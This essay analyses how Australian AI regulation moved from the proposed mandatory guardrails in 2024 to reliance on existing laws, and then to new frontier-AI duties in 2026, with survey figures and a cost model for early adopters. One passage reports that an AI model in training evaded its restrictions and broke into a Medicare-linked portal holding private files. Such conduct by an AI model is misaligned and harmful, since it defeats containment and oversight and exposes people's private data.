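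No bill followed. After the May 2025 election, Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, the industry minister who had launched the proposal. On 21 October 2025 the department published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which it says "evolves" the voluntary standard. It has six practices instead of ten guardrails: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. Much of the content is similar, but a company that had organised its procedures around the ten guardrails now had a different list to follow.

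The National AI Plan came out on 2 December 2025. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, makes established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and doesn't mention the ten guardrails. The law firm MinterEllison said explicitly in a note to clients, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, that Australia would not mandate the guardrails or pass a standalone AI Act. Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted.

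The government confirmed the policy on 1 April 2026, when it finally answered the Senate committee. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) repeats that existing laws are the foundation. It adds that the new AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". The institute has A$29.8 million over four years to test models and advise ministers.

### The case for pausing and the case against

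The best-known argument for a pause came from the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy. In an August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology*, it argued that AI could make the economy considerably more productive and that badly designed rules could hold this back. It considered many AI harms to be familiar ones that existing laws already cover, so it wanted the government to review those laws first and fill any gaps with rules that apply to all technologies. It supported AI-specific rules only for harms that nothing else could address, and it wanted work on the mandatory guardrails to stop until the reviews were finished.

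This order of work is reasonable, and some of the reviews took place. The Treasury found that Australian consumers have the same protections when buying AI products as when buying anything else, and that the law needed only minor clarification. That fits Moffatt's case in Canada, where an old rule about careless statements was enough to hold an airline responsible for its chatbot. But the commission's proposal had no deadline, so a slow review would prolong the pause.

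The government gave similar reasons. It said that existing regulators know their own sectors, that targeted changes are more flexible than one large law, and that its approach gives businesses the confidence to adopt AI. It also promised that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

Critics could quote the government's own 2024 proposal, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which rested on consultations that had shown the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), a group of academics, agreed in their submission and also criticised how Australia enforces its laws. Two of them, Jake Goldenfein and Christine Parker, joined Kimberlee Weatherall in calling the December plan "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025).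 Weatherall had sat on the expert group that led the work on the guardrails, so she knew the proposal well but had a stake in it.

IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports the more specific objection that existing laws leave gaps when software makes high-stakes decisions. A rejected job applicant isn't a customer of the company that made the screening software, so consumer law is little help. Discrimination law may apply, but the applicant must first suspect discrimination and may not know that software was involved. Guardrails 6, 7 and 9 addressed this by requiring notice, a way to object, and records. The Treasury's finding about consumer protection doesn't address these gaps, and the government says in its plan that it is still considering reforms to deal with algorithmic bias.

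There is little sign that the voluntary standard caused the retreat. The plan's main justification is that existing law is strong, not that companies were following the ten guardrails. The voluntary guidance probably made the decision easier to present, since the government could still offer it to businesses that asked what responsible AI meant. But the election, the new minister and the Productivity Commission's advice are enough to explain the change.

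### Companies' confidence and their actual practices

Survey evidence suggested that companies were not already doing enough voluntarily. On the day it published the two lists, the government also released the Responsible AI Index 2024, which the research firm Fifth Quadrant based on a survey of roughly 400 executives. Allens' *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024) reports that 78% of organisations in the survey believed their AI systems aligned with Australia's AI Ethics Principles, but only 29% had implemented the practices to match. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices the survey covered.

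At least 49% of organisations were confident without having the practices, since 78% were confident and only 29% had them. That is about 63% of the confident organisations. Sampling error can't explain such a gap, because with 400 respondents each figure is uncertain by only four or five percentage points.

The index came out on the same day as the ten guardrails, so it doesn't measure whether they worked. It is better evidence about the Ethics Principles, which Australia published as voluntary guidance in 2019. After almost five years, most organisations believed they were following the principles, but most were not doing what the principles required. Most of them could have been honest, because an executive can agree that AI should be fair without knowing whether anybody has tested the company's hiring software for bias.

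The figures are also self-reported, and nobody inspected the companies' systems, so the real gap could be larger. On the other hand, a small business that uses AI only to draft emails may not need all 38 practices. According to Fifth Quadrant's 2025 research, which the National AI Plan cites, another obstacle is that businesses are often unsure who is liable when they adopt AI. The government responded by explaining how existing laws apply. That may help companies that want to comply, but it doesn't identify companies that have overestimated themselves.

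### The return of mandatory rules in 2026

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* contrasted this with the previous year's reliance on existing laws and voluntary standards. But the new standards were mostly about subjects other than those in the ten guardrails. In his speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), Albanese concentrated on where companies build large data centres, how much power and water they use, and whether they can train AI on Australian books and music without permission.

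Albanese also said Australia could impose conditions because AI companies need land and energy, and Australia has plenty of both, but that it had to set its terms before the companies build. Liu found this kind of leverage in the American cybersecurity case and found it lacking in the failed privacy code. It works best on companies that want to build in Australia. The September consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), *Getting it right* (2026), therefore combined requirements for data centres with conditions for AI training.

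That same month, the government learned that in June an OpenAI model in training had got around its restrictions and broken into a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The breach included a section with private files. OpenAI reported it three months later by emailing a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

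PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It argues that the market rewards companies for building capable AI quickly, so regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety". Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November.

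Albanese also announced a new regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists the duties: keep security controls in place throughout development and use, identify and reduce major risks, report incidents to the government, allow independent assessment of models, publish and maintain a safety framework, and adapt as the rules change.

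| | Mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers and users of high-risk AI, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Who checks | Possibly the developer itself, an outside body or a regulator | Independent assessors and a new regulator |
| Reporting incidents to government | Not one of the ten headings | Compulsory |
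| Rights for people affected by AI decisions | Notice and a way to object | Not among the six |
| Status in early December 2026 | Dropped | Bill expected in early 2027 |

The new plan is stricter than the old one for frontier developers. It places no equivalent duties on the employers, banks and insurers that use AI to make decisions about people, although they were a large part of the reason for the 2024 proposal. The break-in partly explains the difference, because it gave ministers a vivid example of a dangerous frontier model but not of unfair hiring software.

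The decision to drop the guardrails shouldn't be blamed for the break-in. Even if Parliament had passed them in 2025, they might not have applied by June 2026, and none was designed to stop an agent escaping from a test. They might, however, have given Australian officials a regulator to call and records to demand.

Other rules are arriving separately. In July, ministers published a list of AI safety priorities, including a digital duty of care for online services and further privacy reform. Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, welcomed the renewed energy. In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, Neely (2026) warns that companies can underestimate piecemeal rules because each one looks narrow.

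### A destination that depends on a later decision

The Australian plan had a good draft, a public consultation and companies that expected to be bound, but no commitment that would survive a change of minister. The government could drop the mandatory guardrails just by stopping work on them, without a vote in parliament.

One of Neely's examples shows how the outcome can differ when the law comes first. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use software to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty applies even if a human reviews the software's output. It resembles guardrail 6 but is weaker, since a line in a privacy policy is much less useful than telling a job applicant directly. But Parliament passed it in late 2024 with a two-year lead time, and ministers would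 have needed a new law to stop it. The duty survived the election and the turn to lighter regulation.

The disclosure rule was also narrower and cheaper than the ten guardrails, which helps explain why nobody fought hard to repeal it. A date fixed in a statute can still be postponed, as the EU did with its high-risk duties. But opponents have to win a vote to change a rule that is already law, whereas they can defeat a promised one by waiting. If Australia wanted companies to practise first, it could have passed the guardrails in 2024 and delayed the penalties.

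The same risk applies to the November announcement. Until the bill passes, the government has only promised binding rules again, and the regulator has no legal powers over frontier companies.

### Whether early adopters gained or lost

Nobody seems to have compared companies that adopted the ten guardrails early with similar companies that waited, so any answer depends on why a company adopted them. Suppose that setting up the practices in 2024 cost A$200,000, and that doing it in a hurry after a law passed would cost A$300,000. For a company that cared only about the law, acting early made sense if the chance of a law was above two thirds:

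200,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 67%

In September 2024 a company could reasonably have put that chance at 80%, because the government had published a draft and law firms were calling regulation "forthcoming". Waiting then had an expected cost of 0.8 × A$300,000 = A$240,000, so the company would have spent the A$200,000 to comply. By December 2025 that spending would have looked like a mistake, because a competitor that ignored the standard had saved the money and the company had gained no legal protection by complying.

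The result changes if the practices are useful even without a law. If they saved the company A$100,000 by catching errors or winning contracts, the net cost of acting early was A$100,000, and a one-in-three chance of a law would have justified it. Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* told companies that they still needed AI governance, even though the plan had reduced their compliance burden, because existing laws still applied to their systems. An early adopter that had kept a list of its AI systems under guardrail 9 can also comply more easily with the December privacy rule, because it already knows which systems help to make decisions about people.

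Companies that adopted the guardrails to run their AI better probably kept most of the benefit, but those that did so only to get ahead of the law probably lost money. The second group matters more to the argument that guardrails can bridge the time until standards exist, because a promise of future law is supposed to persuade companies that wouldn't otherwise adopt them. After 2025, those companies have a good reason to wait until the next Australian bill has passed.
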